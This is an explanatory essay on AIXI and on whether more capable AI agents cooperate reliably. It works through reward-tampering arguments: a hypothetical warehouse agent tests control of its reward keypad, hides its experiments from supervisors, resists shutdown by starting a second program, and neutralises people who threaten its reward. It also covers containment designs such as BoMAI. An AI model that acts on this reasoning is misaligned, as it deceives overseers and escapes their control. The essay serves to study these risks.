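# Whether greater capability makes an AI agent's cooperation more stable or more dangerous

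## What is AIXI, and what does the question about cooperation ask?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether AI systems will keep behaving well as they become more capable. Some think a present-day system helps people and keeps to agreements largely because it can't yet find or carry out a course of action that would serve its own objective better, and they expect it to stop behaving well once it can. Others expect good behaviour to persist or grow stronger. They argue that a more capable agent has more to gain from cooperating, or that an agent with decent goals gets better at pursuing them.

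Much of this argument relies on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described it in 2000 and set it out at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). AIXI can learn about any environment that a computer program could generate, and it picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it, but it serves as a limiting case, like a frictionless surface in physics. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, describe AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, though they acknowledge a significant gap between the theory and today's practice. If real systems do tend towards AIXI as they improve, which is disputed, then we can predict how they will treat others from how AIXI would.

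### Agents, rewards and unknown environments

An agent, in Hutter's sense, is anything that exchanges signals with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for any history, and the best policy collects the most reward over the agent's lifetime.

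The reward can represent almost any goal. Someone who wants an agent to play chess can give it a positive reward for each win and a negative one for each loss. But the reward is the only part of AIXI's definition that can specify a goal. The definition includes nothing about other agents, their interests, or why someone gives the rewards.

Hutter points out that if an agent knew its environment exactly, and had a finite lifetime and finitely many actions and percepts, one could in principle go through every possible behaviour and keep the best. A machine with unlimited computation could play chess this way, but it couldn't drive a car this way, because no one can give it a complete description of the road and the other drivers. AIXI's central idea is a way to act well without that description.

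AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its percepts as a hypothesis about its environment. Each program reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. Before any data come in, AIXI gives a program of length *L* bits a weight of 2 to the power of minus *L*. This weighting is called the universal prior, and it goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. If a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, receives fair coin flips as input, the weight is exactly the chance that the first *L* flips spell out that particular program.

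Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and Occam's razor favours the simpler ones. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates both maxims with the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, which could be the opening digits of π or of the fraction 355/113. The two first differ at the eighth digit, which is 6 in π and 9 in the fraction. Until an agent sees that digit, thinking harder about the data can't settle which source is the true one, and any preference it has must come from its prior.

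The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the prior depends on the choice of universal machine. The standard defence is that any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator of fixed size. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains that the resulting priors therefore differ only by a constant factor. That factor matters less in the very long run than before it, and Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

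New percepts change the weights by Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis has its weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the percept that actually came, and divided by the average probability that all the hypotheses together gave to it. In symbols, where $w_\nu$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu$, $e$ is the new percept and $\xi$ is the weighted average of all hypotheses:

$$w_\nu \leftarrow w_\nu \cdot \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

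A program that involves no chance gives every percept a probability of 1 or 0, so a single wrong prediction rules it out permanently.

Suppose that only two such programs fit everything an agent has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their prior weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the prior favours the shorter program by 4 to 1, or 80% to 20% once the weights are scaled to add up to one. More data that both programs predict leaves that ratio unchanged. But if the agent then receives a percept that only the 12-bit program predicted, the shorter program's weight falls to zero and the longer one's rises to 100%, however strongly the prior favoured the shorter one.

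Solomonoff proved a bound on this method's errors when it is used only for prediction. In Catt's restatement for sequences of zeros and ones, if a computable process generates the sequence, then the expected squared errors of the predictions, summed over all time, are at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that process. If that program is 100 bits long, the total over an infinite future is at most about 35.

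### From prediction to action

AIXI joins this predictor to a planner. In cycle *k* it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. $U$ is the universal machine, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is that program's length in bits.

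The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the agent's actions, would print exactly this string of observations and rewards. All of AIXI's learning happens in this sum, because the string includes the past and so excludes any program that contradicts the history. The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end in one possible future. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over the environment's possible responses, and each maximum picks the best action once the agent has seen the response. The symbol "arg max" means that the output is the action with the highest value, rather than the value itself. Computer scientists call this alternating procedure expectimax.

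The two programs from before show what it does. Suppose the agent can play safe for a reward of 10, whichever program is true, or take a gamble that gives 0 under the 10-bit program and 40 under the 12-bit one. With one cycle left, the gamble has an expected reward of 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the agent plays safe. With two cycles left, gambling first still gives up 2 in expected reward on that cycle, but it reveals which program is true. The agent can then choose the better option on the last cycle, for an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16. Gambling first therefore has an expected total of 24, compared with 20 for playing safe twice. The agent explores when doing so raises its expected total reward, without needing a separate instruction to explore.

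The example also shows how much depends on the horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent counts rewards. Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. It matters for cooperation because a sacrifice now often brings a benefit later.

Such an agent is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments weighted by the universal prior. In a particular environment, many agents could do better. Hutter gives the example of a world in which the first action leads to either permanent reward or permanent zero, and the agent has no way to tell which action leads to which. An agent that does well in this world would fail in one where the outcomes are swapped, no matter how intelligent it is.

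Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) report in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that AIXI doesn't in general explore enough to eventually act as well as the best agent for whichever environment it is in, and that with a bad prior it can perform poorly even in the long run. Catt's stronger claim, that AIXI will eventually match that agent, is therefore overstated.

### What limits a real agent

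AIXI is uncomputable, which means no program can work out its actions exactly. The problem starts with the last sum in the formula, because evaluating it requires finding out which programs reproduce the history, and some programs run forever without printing the next symbol. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell a program that will never finish from one that is only slow. A computer can keep running candidate programs and adding the weight of each one that succeeds, so its estimate rises towards the true sum, but it can never calculate how much is still missing.

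Hutter thought in 2003 that a long enough computation would eventually settle on AIXI's action, even if nobody could tell when it had. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that even this isn't true of the standard definition. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and it is hard to find out whether they do. Another is the way the definition handles an endless future. Both problems go away if one defines the value of the future step by step and accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. This matters if AIXI is treated as the limit of increasing capability, because a computation can converge on the near-optimal version, given enough time, but not on the exact one.

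Hutter also constructed AIXI*tl*, a variant that a finite machine could run. Here *t* limits the computing time per cycle and *l* limits program length. AIXI*tl* searches over policies, which are programs that must each output a proposed action and an estimate of the future reward they will earn. It keeps only the programs for which it can find a proof, up to some set length, that the estimate is never too high. In each cycle it runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. By a measure based on these estimates, AIXI*tl* is at least as good as any policy within the bounds that has such a proof. A policy that acts well but lacks such a proof may still beat it.

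The bounded version takes computation time of order *t* × 2^*l* per cycle. For programs of 100 bits, the factor 2^*l* is about 10^30. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that this version needs a finite computer, though one too large to physically exist, while AIXI needs an infinite one.

Every physical agent has limited compute and limited data. The compute limit restricts how many hypotheses and plans the agent can examine. The data limit restricts what it has observed, and so what it can tell apart. Hutter counts the separation of the two among the key insights behind his theory, and two of his examples illustrate it. One is a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used public-key cipher. The public key already determines the two secret primes that unlock the message, so an agent with enough computation, such as AIXI, needs almost no further information to read it. A real computer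 can't read it because finding the primes takes too long. The other example is a task like opening a combination lock, where one answer out of a huge number earns a reward and nothing in the history hints at which. More computation doesn't help here, so AIXI has to try the answers one after another, as any other agent would.

The same distinction applies to misbehaviour. An agent may fail to cheat because the scheme is too intricate for it to work out, which faster hardware would fix, or because it doesn't know that nobody is watching, which it can learn only from experience. An agent may also lack power, so that it knows how to take something but has no means of taking it.

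### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a conflict between private gain and common good. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs here are as follows, with the row player's first in each pair.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

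A player who defects earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Because defecting always earns 1 more, two players who each care only about their own score will both defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated. A player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other player gets 3 more.

AIXI treats the other player as part of its environment and predicts that player's moves as it would predict the weather. Suppose the payoffs are AIXI's rewards, there is only one round, and the other player's move is independent of AIXI's under every hypothesis. Defecting then yields a reward 1 higher than cooperating under each hypothesis, so AIXI defects however it weights them.

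Real dealings are rarely this simple, and agents do cooperate, for quite different kinds of reasons. For example, two software agents might trade goods every week on behalf of two firms. Each can cooperate by delivering in full or defect by delivering less than agreed, with the payoffs shown in the table.

### Three grounds for the same behaviour

One agent delivers in full because that earns it more. Its partner weighs some of the deliveries, and if it finds a short one, it will deliver short for the next ten weeks. A single short delivery gains the agent 1. If the partner finds out, the agent earns 1 a week instead of 3 for ten weeks, a loss of 20. So the agent earns more on average by delivering in full as long as the chance of discovery is above 1 in 20.

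More capability can make this agent either more honest or more likely to cheat. Foresight favours honesty, since a short-sighted agent would see the gain of 1 and miss the loss of 20. But an agent that is good at concealment can bring the chance of discovery below 5%, which favours cheating. Cooperation that rests on incentives is only as stable as they are, and whether capability changes them depends on the situation as much as on the agent.

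Another agent delivers in full although it would gain by cheating. Its partner catches only one short delivery in a hundred, so the expected loss from cheating is 0.2 against a gain of 1, but some limit keeps the agent from cheating. Perhaps its search for plans has never found a way to fool the scales, which is a compute limit. Perhaps it has seen too few inspections and believes that they catch one short delivery in ten, which is a data limit. Or perhaps someone else loads the lorries. In each case, we should expect the agent to cooperate until the limit is removed and then stop, even though what it wants hasn't changed, and its partner couldn't predict this from its good record.

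Ignorance can also make an agent behave worse. An agent that puts the chance of discovery at 1% when it is really 10% will cheat, and better data will make it honest. Removing an agent's limits brings its behaviour into line with what actually serves its goals. This makes a purely selfish agent behave worse only where cheating really is the better policy.

A third kind of agent delivers in full because its own goals include its partner's welfare. Suppose it values each unit of the partner's payoff at some fraction *w* of a unit of its own. Full delivery lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so it cooperates whenever 3*w* is more than 1, or *w* is above one third. The chance of discovery doesn't affect this calculation, so the agent would deliver in full even if defection could not be discovered. Of the three, only this agent has a cooperative disposition, a lasting tendency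 to cooperate even where defection would raise its own payoff and go unpunished. Greater capability should make it a better partner, since it will find more ways to help the other side.

Even so, a good disposition can fail. It has to survive whatever further learning makes the agent more capable, and it has to attach to the partner's real welfare rather than to a proxy, such as the partner's reports of being satisfied. It also has to be strong enough to outweigh what the agent could gain by harming the partner. A more capable agent may find a scheme that gains it 10 while the partner still loses 3, and it would turn that down only if its *w* were above 3.3. An agent that weighs its partner's interests equally with its own would go ahead.

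AIXI is defined to act only on the basis of its reward. A designer could include the partner's welfare in that reward, and AIXI would then act like an agent that cares, as long as the reward tracked that welfare. Hutter noted in 2003 that sufficiently intelligent agents might instead raise their rewards by manipulating or threatening the people who issue them. AIXI also has no compute limit that could keep it honest. It cooperates when it expects cooperation to bring the most reward, or when it lacks the data or power to do better.

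The three trading agents all deliver in full every week, and each pair collects its 3 and 3. An observer can tell them apart only by changing the conditions, for example by announcing that inspections will stop or by explaining to the agent how to fool the scales. The agent that was honest for profit should start to cheat once inspections end, the one that didn't know how to cheat should do so once it learns how, and the one that cares should keep delivering in full. Even this test can mislead, because an agent that suspects a trap also has a selfish reason to keep delivering.

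In these terms, the pessimists in the dispute about capability hold that present AI systems behave well mainly because they are unable to do otherwise. Their opponents reply that the good behaviour rests on incentives or values that will persist. It could also rest on a mixture of these, in which case it can fail even when the values are real. Take an agent with *w* = 0.2. It gains 1 from a short delivery and counts its partner's loss as 0.6, so a temptation of 0.4 remains. If it is caught, ten weeks of mutual defection lose each side 20, which this agent counts as 24. When inspections catch one short delivery in twenty, the expected loss is 1.2, which is enough to deter it. If the agent then becomes so good at concealment that inspections catch only one in a hundred, the expected loss falls to 0.24, and the agent delivers short even though it cares about its partner exactly as much as before.

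## What would AIXI do to the people who reward it?

The trading agents received their payoffs automatically, as players in a game do. Outside a game, somebody has to issue the reward, perhaps by pressing a key or writing a program that grades the agent's work. The key, the program and the person are all part of the environment that AIXI learns about. If AIXI finds a way to get the reward without doing the work, nothing in its definition makes it prefer doing the work. Researchers call it reward tampering when an agent gains reward by interfering with the process that issues it instead of doing the intended work.

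In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving an agent modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device the agent can program to replace its incoming percepts with any others. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would set the box to show the highest reward in every cycle. An agent with some other goal would do much the same if it judged success by its percepts, and an agent that tries to predict its percepts could make them trivially predictable. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only one that seeks knowledge had a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing from percepts it has chosen itself.

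The delusion box gives the agent an opportunity to interfere with its reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, argues more broadly that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover such an opportunity for itself by learning how its reward reaches it. In an article for general readers in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent.

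### Two explanations of the same reward

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse. Every evening a supervisor inspects the day's work and types a score between 0 and 1 into a keypad, and a cable carries the score to the agent as its reward. The agent has to work out whether the reward depends on how well the warehouse ran, as the builders intended (the work explanation), or on whatever number comes down the cable (the cable explanation).

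As long as the supervisor scores accurately and nobody touches the equipment, both explanations predict the same rewards, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. A thousand days of good work and high scores don't make the agent any surer that good work is what earns the reward. The explanations' predictions differ only for situations that haven't come up, such as what the reward would be if the agent typed in a 1 itself after a bad day. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes Cohen as saying that the key insight of the 2022 paper is that advanced agents will have to question how their rewards depend on their actions.

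The cable explanation is also true, so any accident that makes the two explanations predict different rewards will favour it. If the supervisor once types 0.9 when the work deserved 0.6, a program that ties reward strictly to the quality of the work makes a wrong prediction and is ruled out. A program that allows for typing errors survives, but it is longer and so starts with less weight. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) makes a similar point about teaching an AI from statements that people have labelled true or false. A single wrong label refutes the hypothesis that the labels track the truth, but not the hypothesis that they track which button somebody pressed.

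In practice there are more than two explanations, because several steps lie between the work and the reward. The supervisor forms an opinion and presses a key, which sends a signal, and the computer stores a number. An agent that thinks the supervisor's opinion counts can deceive her. One that thinks the keypress counts can threaten her, and one that thinks the signal counts can produce it without her. Cohen argues that replacing scores with other feedback, such as comparisons between actions, doesn't solve the problem. All feedback reaches the agent by some physical route, and an agent that has to learn how its world works will consider the possibility that only what happens along that route matters.

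### What a test is worth

The agent could settle the question with an experiment, such as typing in one day's score itself. Suppose it has 1,002 days left and honest work earns it 0.5 a day, or 501 in total. The experiment takes two days, during which the agent earns nothing, so it costs 1. If the work explanation turns out to be right, the agent goes back to work and earns 500 over the remaining 1,000 days. If the cable explanation is right, it can give itself the top score of 1 every day and earn 1,000, a gain of 500. Writing $p$ for the probability of the cable explanation, the expected total from experimenting is

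$$(1-p)\cdot 500 + p\cdot 1000 = 500 + 500p$$

This is more than 501 whenever $p$ is above 1/500, or 0.2%. An agent that is 99% sure that only good work brings reward would still do better on average by checking (505 against 501).

Under the universal prior, this threshold corresponds to a difference in program length, measured in bits. If the shortest program for the cable explanation is 8 bits longer than the one for the work explanation, and no others matter, then $p$ is 1 in 257, and the agent runs the experiment. If it is 9 bits longer, $p$ is 1 in 513, and the agent doesn't. A longer future makes the agent more willing to experiment. With a million days left after the experiment, the possible gain is 500,000, and the agent would run it even if the cable program were 18 bits longer. Each doubling of the horizon offsets about one more bit of extra length in the cable program.

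The risk of being caught, by contrast, discourages testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the supervisor notices the experiment and switches the agent off for good before it earns anything more. The expected total falls to 0.9 × (500 + 500*p*), and the agent should test only if *p* is above about 11%. Supervision can therefore deter an agent from experimenting even if it has some suspicion of the truth. But if the agent learns to hide its experiments, the threshold drops back to 0.2%, even though its goal and its beliefs about the reward have not changed.

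### The six assumptions

Cohen's essay restates six assumptions from the 2022 paper. They concern an agent that plans over the long term towards a goal in an environment it doesn't fully know. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can.
2. An advanced agent probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
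3. It probably has no large built-in bias towards the goal that people intended and against the goal of controlling the physical signal.
4. Experiments that would tell these two goals apart are possible, and they are cheap whichever goal is the real one.
5. If we can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it.
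6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less than optimal one in a game, if the game can be won.

AIXI easily meets the assumption about hypotheses because it considers every computable one. There is a separate dispute about whether trained systems pursue reward as a goal or are only shaped by it.

An agent can be designed to violate the assumption that it weighs up learning rationally, and Cohen names two kinds that would. A quantiliser picks at random from the better-scoring actions among those a person might plausibly take, so it seldom does anything a person never would. A pessimistic agent prepares for the worst of the explanations it finds plausible. In the warehouse, honest work earns 501 under either explanation, while experimenting earns 500 if the work explanation is right. The pessimist therefore never experiments as long as it finds the work explanation plausible,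 however likely the cable explanation is. In his doctoral thesis, Cohen (2023) defends this kind of pessimism as a path to safe agents. He worries that quantilisers may never be very capable, and he thinks an agent can hardly be extremely competent without choosing rationally what to learn about.

More depends on the assumption about bias. If the agent starts out nearly certain of the work explanation, it never runs a test. Cohen replies that the assumption requires only that the agent not dismiss the cable explanation in advance. An agent that dismissed a hypothesis people find reasonable would, he argues, probably dismiss many others too, which would make it less competent in general. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a designer might be able to make an agent dogmatic about one question only. The bias wouldn't need to be very large, since a penalty of 100 bits on every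 program of the cable type would deter the warehouse agent over any realistic horizon. But nobody knows how to look at an arbitrary program and tell which type it belongs to.

Cohen argues that the agent could run the test with little loss of reward. Preventing this would mean ruling out every such test among all the things the agent could do, and he doubts that human operators could manage that. He also thinks it would help little to have a person approve each action beforehand. An agent that wants power already has to avoid suspicious-looking actions, so the approval step adds no new constraint. An alarm has a similar weakness if the agent learns to avoid setting it off. Suppose the supervisor never gives a score above 0.9, and an alarm goes off if the agent expects a higher one. The warehouse agent can then plan to give itself exactly 0.9. Its daily gain from tampering falls from 0.5 to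 0.4, which raises the threshold for testing only from 0.2% to 0.25%.

All this is more convincing for an agent far more capable than its overseers than for one roughly equal to them. Assigning a burden of proof also provides no evidence that a test that sacrifices little reward exists. Cohen accepts that a short horizon casts serious doubt on the assumption. If the warehouse agent counted only the next four days and spent two of them on the experiment, it could gain at most 1, so it would test only if it were already certain.

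The argument needs the remaining two assumptions to get from a successful test to lasting control. Cohen restricts the claim about winning games to agents that could take over the world if they tried, and says he doesn't expect merely human-level AI to pose this risk by itself. This restriction makes the assumption easier to accept, but leaves open how soon, or whether, such an agent will exist. The other assumption, that an advanced agent can probably do anything we can't prove impossible, has a known exception when the agent is locked in a room where such a proof is available.

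Cohen also estimates probabilities for these matters, and makes them deliberately optimistic. He gives a 25% chance that a strong bias towards the intended goal would protect at least 35% of the dangerously advanced agents that incautious developers run, and a 3% chance that it would protect 90% of them. He allows a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails for every such agent. Laws, or a group powerful enough to police everyone else, contribute 48%, and the chance that almost nobody is careless contributes 3%. The total chance of survival is then at most 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe at some point if someone deploys artificial general intelligence by 2070. These figures are one researcher's judgements and have limited value as a forecast. Cohen also warns readers not to infer from the optimistic figures which route to survival he thinks is more likely.

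### Why a weaker agent leaves the keypad alone

An agent with limited compute may never think of the cable explanation. AIXI gives some weight to every program, but a bounded agent examines only a few and effectively assigns zero probability to the rest. Even if the agent thinks of the explanation, it may not be able to plan how to reach the keypad without being seen. In either case, it works honestly until its compute limit is removed.

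Limited data can have the same effect, even on an agent with unlimited compute. Cohen gives the example of an agent that has only ever seen chessboards and played chess. The simplest account of its experience is that the world is a chessboard and that winning brings reward. To suspect that a reward mechanism exists, it would have to consider a world that contains the Earth, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won. That world takes far longer to describe. If the description is 1,000 bits longer, the agent would need a horizon of around 2^1,000 games before testing this possibility became worthwhile. With only this experience, even AIXI would keep playing chess.

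The warehouse agent, by contrast, has seen supervisors, cables and keypads. Any program that explains its percepts must already describe those things, so the cable explanation adds only a little to the program's length. The agent needs much the same knowledge to run a warehouse as to suspect the keypad. Cohen expects most advanced agents to be like this, because useful work generally happens in the real world and he expects developers to build agents on models that have already learned about it.

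The data limit also qualifies a claim about AIXI. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that the hypothesis "my reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer" will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs, because it is true. But a true hypothesis gains on a rival only when the two predict different things and the agent sees which one happens, and AIXI doesn't always explore enough to see this. If its prior puts the cable explanation below the threshold, and no accident ever tests the two against each other, AIXI could keep working honestly for its whole life.

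### Would it stop once it had the reward?

Suppose the warehouse agent has confirmed the cable explanation and has 1,000 days left. One might expect it to set the score to 1 and then sit still, since 1 is the maximum reward. It would have no reason to harm anybody if nobody could interrupt it.

But people would probably want their warehouse back. Suppose there is a 1% chance each morning that they cut the cable for good, after which the agent gets no reward. It can then expect only about 99 days of full reward, compared with 500 from honest work, so an agent that understands its situation leaves the keypad alone. Tampering is the better choice only if the daily risk is below about 0.16%. At 0.01%, for example, the agent can expect about 952 days of full reward. An agent that can't defend its control of the reward therefore has a selfish reason to keep working, but one that can defend it has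 a reason to arrange its defences before anyone notices.

An agent that only maximises its reward can become a threat to people who mean it no harm. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that takes over the world and then neutralises every intelligent threat to its position, meaning people. They regard this as correct behaviour for a reward maximiser. Similarly, according to LawZero's profile of Michael Cohen, his later work suggests that such agents would probably compete with us for resources, and win, to secure their control over certain observations. Ring and Orseau had argued in 2011 that, under reasonable conditions, their reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

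Being able to switch the agent off may not help. Cohen considers a design in which the agent plans as if nobody could ever press its off-switch, so it has no reason to guard the switch. The agent might still expect that someone could unplug or bomb it, so it would favor a plan that survives this. It could start a second program to protect the reward signal, and that program would keep running after people switched off the original.

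How far the agent would go depends on how much reward it must give up to become safer and how long it expects to benefit. Once the daily risk is down to 0.01%, removing it would gain the warehouse agent at most another 48 in expected reward. If attacking people would lose it more than that, or might provoke them into fighting back, it does better to leave them alone. With a much longer future, even a tiny daily risk adds up to a large loss, and the agent has nothing else to spend its effort on because its daily reward is already at the maximum. So the conclusion that it would remove every threat holds only if the agent has a long horizon and people remain a threat that it can remove with little loss of reward. An agent with a short horizon, or one that people couldn't interrupt anyway, might well do nothing.

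### An exception by design

The incentive to tamper depends on what the agent maximises and what it can reach, so a designer could try to change either. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, don't expect physical protection, such as isolating or encrypting the reward function, to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. They propose instead that the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. The agent then has no incentive to rewrite that function, because the inflated scores that would follow don't count under the current one. Cohen objects that the agent could still feed false observations into its current function. He adds that the remedy for this requires the designers to give the agent a perfect model of the world, which nobody can write.

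Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's own proposal, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), also changes the agent's surroundings and horizon. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and it chooses its actions only to get reward within the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are 0.

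BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then it has received every reward it was trying to get. In terms of the warehouse calculation, tampering from outside would gain it nothing, so the test isn't worth making at any probability. This requires both the room and the short horizon. An agent in the same room that cared about next year's rewards could talk the operator into doing something outside that would pay off later. A short-sighted agent with an internet connection might manage to take over its reward before the episode ended.

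A problem similar to the one with the cable remains. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, where somebody could alter them later. BoMAI might therefore suspect that its reward is the number finally stored rather than the one the operator typed. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both hypotheses fit all the data. An agent that believed its reward was the stored number would have a reason to trick the operator into starting some outside process that would later change it. So outside power must be useless to BoMAI, and BoMAI must also believe that it is.

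Cohen and colleagues address this through the prior. AIXI averages over all models of its world, but BoMAI acts on the single most probable one, and its prior penalises models for the memory they use during an episode. A model that simulates only the room during the episode can update the outside world afterwards, with unlimited memory. A model in which this episode's rewards depend on outside events, which in turn depend on this episode's actions, must track those events before it can produce a reward, and that should take extra memory. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's prior weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.001, ten extra units reduce the weight by a factor of 10^30.

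The authors call a model benign if the rewards in it don't depend on outside events that the same episode's actions bring about. Their main safety theorem states that

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\,[\text{from some episode onwards, BoMAI's model is always benign}] = 1$$

A severe enough memory penalty can make it as likely as we want, short of certain, that BoMAI will eventually have no reason to seek power in the outside world.

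### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers and that the computer works as intended. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than some perfectly accurate model. Cohen and colleagues tested a loose version of this memory claim on ten standard control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that performed above the median and measured its widest layer. Tasks with two to four state variables needed layers of 8 to 24 units, and the two tasks with 24 state variables needed 400 and 1,600. These results fit the idea that larger environments take more memory to model, but they don't show whether adding the outside world to a model of the room requires more memory. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question.

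BoMAI's safety doesn't depend on its being weak. In some episodes a human mentor, who isn't the operator, chooses its actions. BoMAI is more likely to hand over to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so, and this probability falls towards zero as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better. They also argue that it would stick to its task even if it became omniscient and knew exactly how to seize its reward.

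BoMAI becomes less dangerous as it learns about its room, because it recognises more surely that outside power is of no use to it. This reverses the usual pattern, seen in the warehouse agent, which becomes more likely to tamper as it learns about cables. Both agents plan to get as much reward as they can. One becomes a threat and the other doesn't because they differ in how far ahead they count rewards, what they can reach while those rewards are still undecided, and which explanations their priors give more weight to, not because they differ in intelligence.

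The theorem covers only the long run, and it doesn't establish how many episodes will pass before BoMAI's model becomes benign and stays so. In the discussion thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen says he suspects the agent lacks outside ambitions throughout its lifetime, but he put "asymptotically" in the title because he had proved no more than that. The informal argument is that BoMAI will learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, since the rule is simple and the mentor can demonstrate it many times, but an agent with a wrong model could do harm in the meantime.

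BoMAI can still misbehave inside the room. It earns its reward by convincing the operator, so it has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. It might even threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high score, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing once he leaves, since BoMAI can affect the outside world only through him. This works only if he knows which of his actions would carry out the threat, or is willing to take none at all.

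BoMAI as defined needs far too much computation to build. A more practical agent might share its features, but Cohen doubts that many developers would choose to build one. He writes in his essay that the sealed room would be an ordeal to set up, and he expects many people and organisations to want agents that plan over the long term and keep learning as they work.

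## Do trained systems approach AIXI as they become more capable?

A developer could build an agent like BoMAI, but most developers train neural networks, first on large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to take the kinds of action that brought reward. Nobody programs these systems with AIXI's formula, so conclusions about AIXI apply to them only if they come to resemble AIXI as they improve.

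When the AI safety organisation AIXI Labs announced its founding in July 2026, its founders said they believe that long-horizon reinforcement learning agents that keep learning as they work converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They also said that this claim needs a more rigorous basis, and that they aren't sure what path the agents would take or how close to AIXI they would get. For example, they don't know how best to model an agent that reasons about itself while it improves, or how limits on computation and model size affect its preference for simple explanations. They also leave open whether some other predictor might be better than Solomonoff's.

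One of the founders, Cole Wyeth, provisionally takes a weaker position, the "modest stance". On this view, the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence already show up in AIXI, and a simpler model would miss some of them. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning usually rule out catastrophes by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, but AIXI's theory doesn't make that assumption. The modest stance doesn't require trained systems to approach AIXI. If it is right, AIXI is useful for finding things that could go wrong, but that is no reason to expect real systems to go wrong in the same way.

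### Two claims about convergence

A commenter on the announcement finds it plausible that one can mathematically define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI. But the commenter sees little reason to believe that systems trained by popular methods form such a sequence as they become more capable and plan further ahead.

The mathematical claim is well supported. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. Leike and Hutter also show that a long enough computation settles on a near-optimal version of AIXI's action. Their result can be used to build a sequence of agents in which agent number *n* runs that computation for *n* steps and then acts. In any given situation, every agent beyond some number will choose a near-optimal action. But that number differs between situations, and no program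 can work it out in general, so an agent far along the sequence may still act badly in a situation it hasn't met.

Joel Veness and colleagues wrote a program that approximates AIXI in 2011. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) describes this program, MC-AIXI, as combining a restricted class of predictors with a planner that samples possible futures. But companies don't make their language models more capable by giving MC-AIXI more computing time, so its existence doesn't support the claim that trained systems approach AIXI as they become more capable.

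### How close is a language model to AIXI's predictor?

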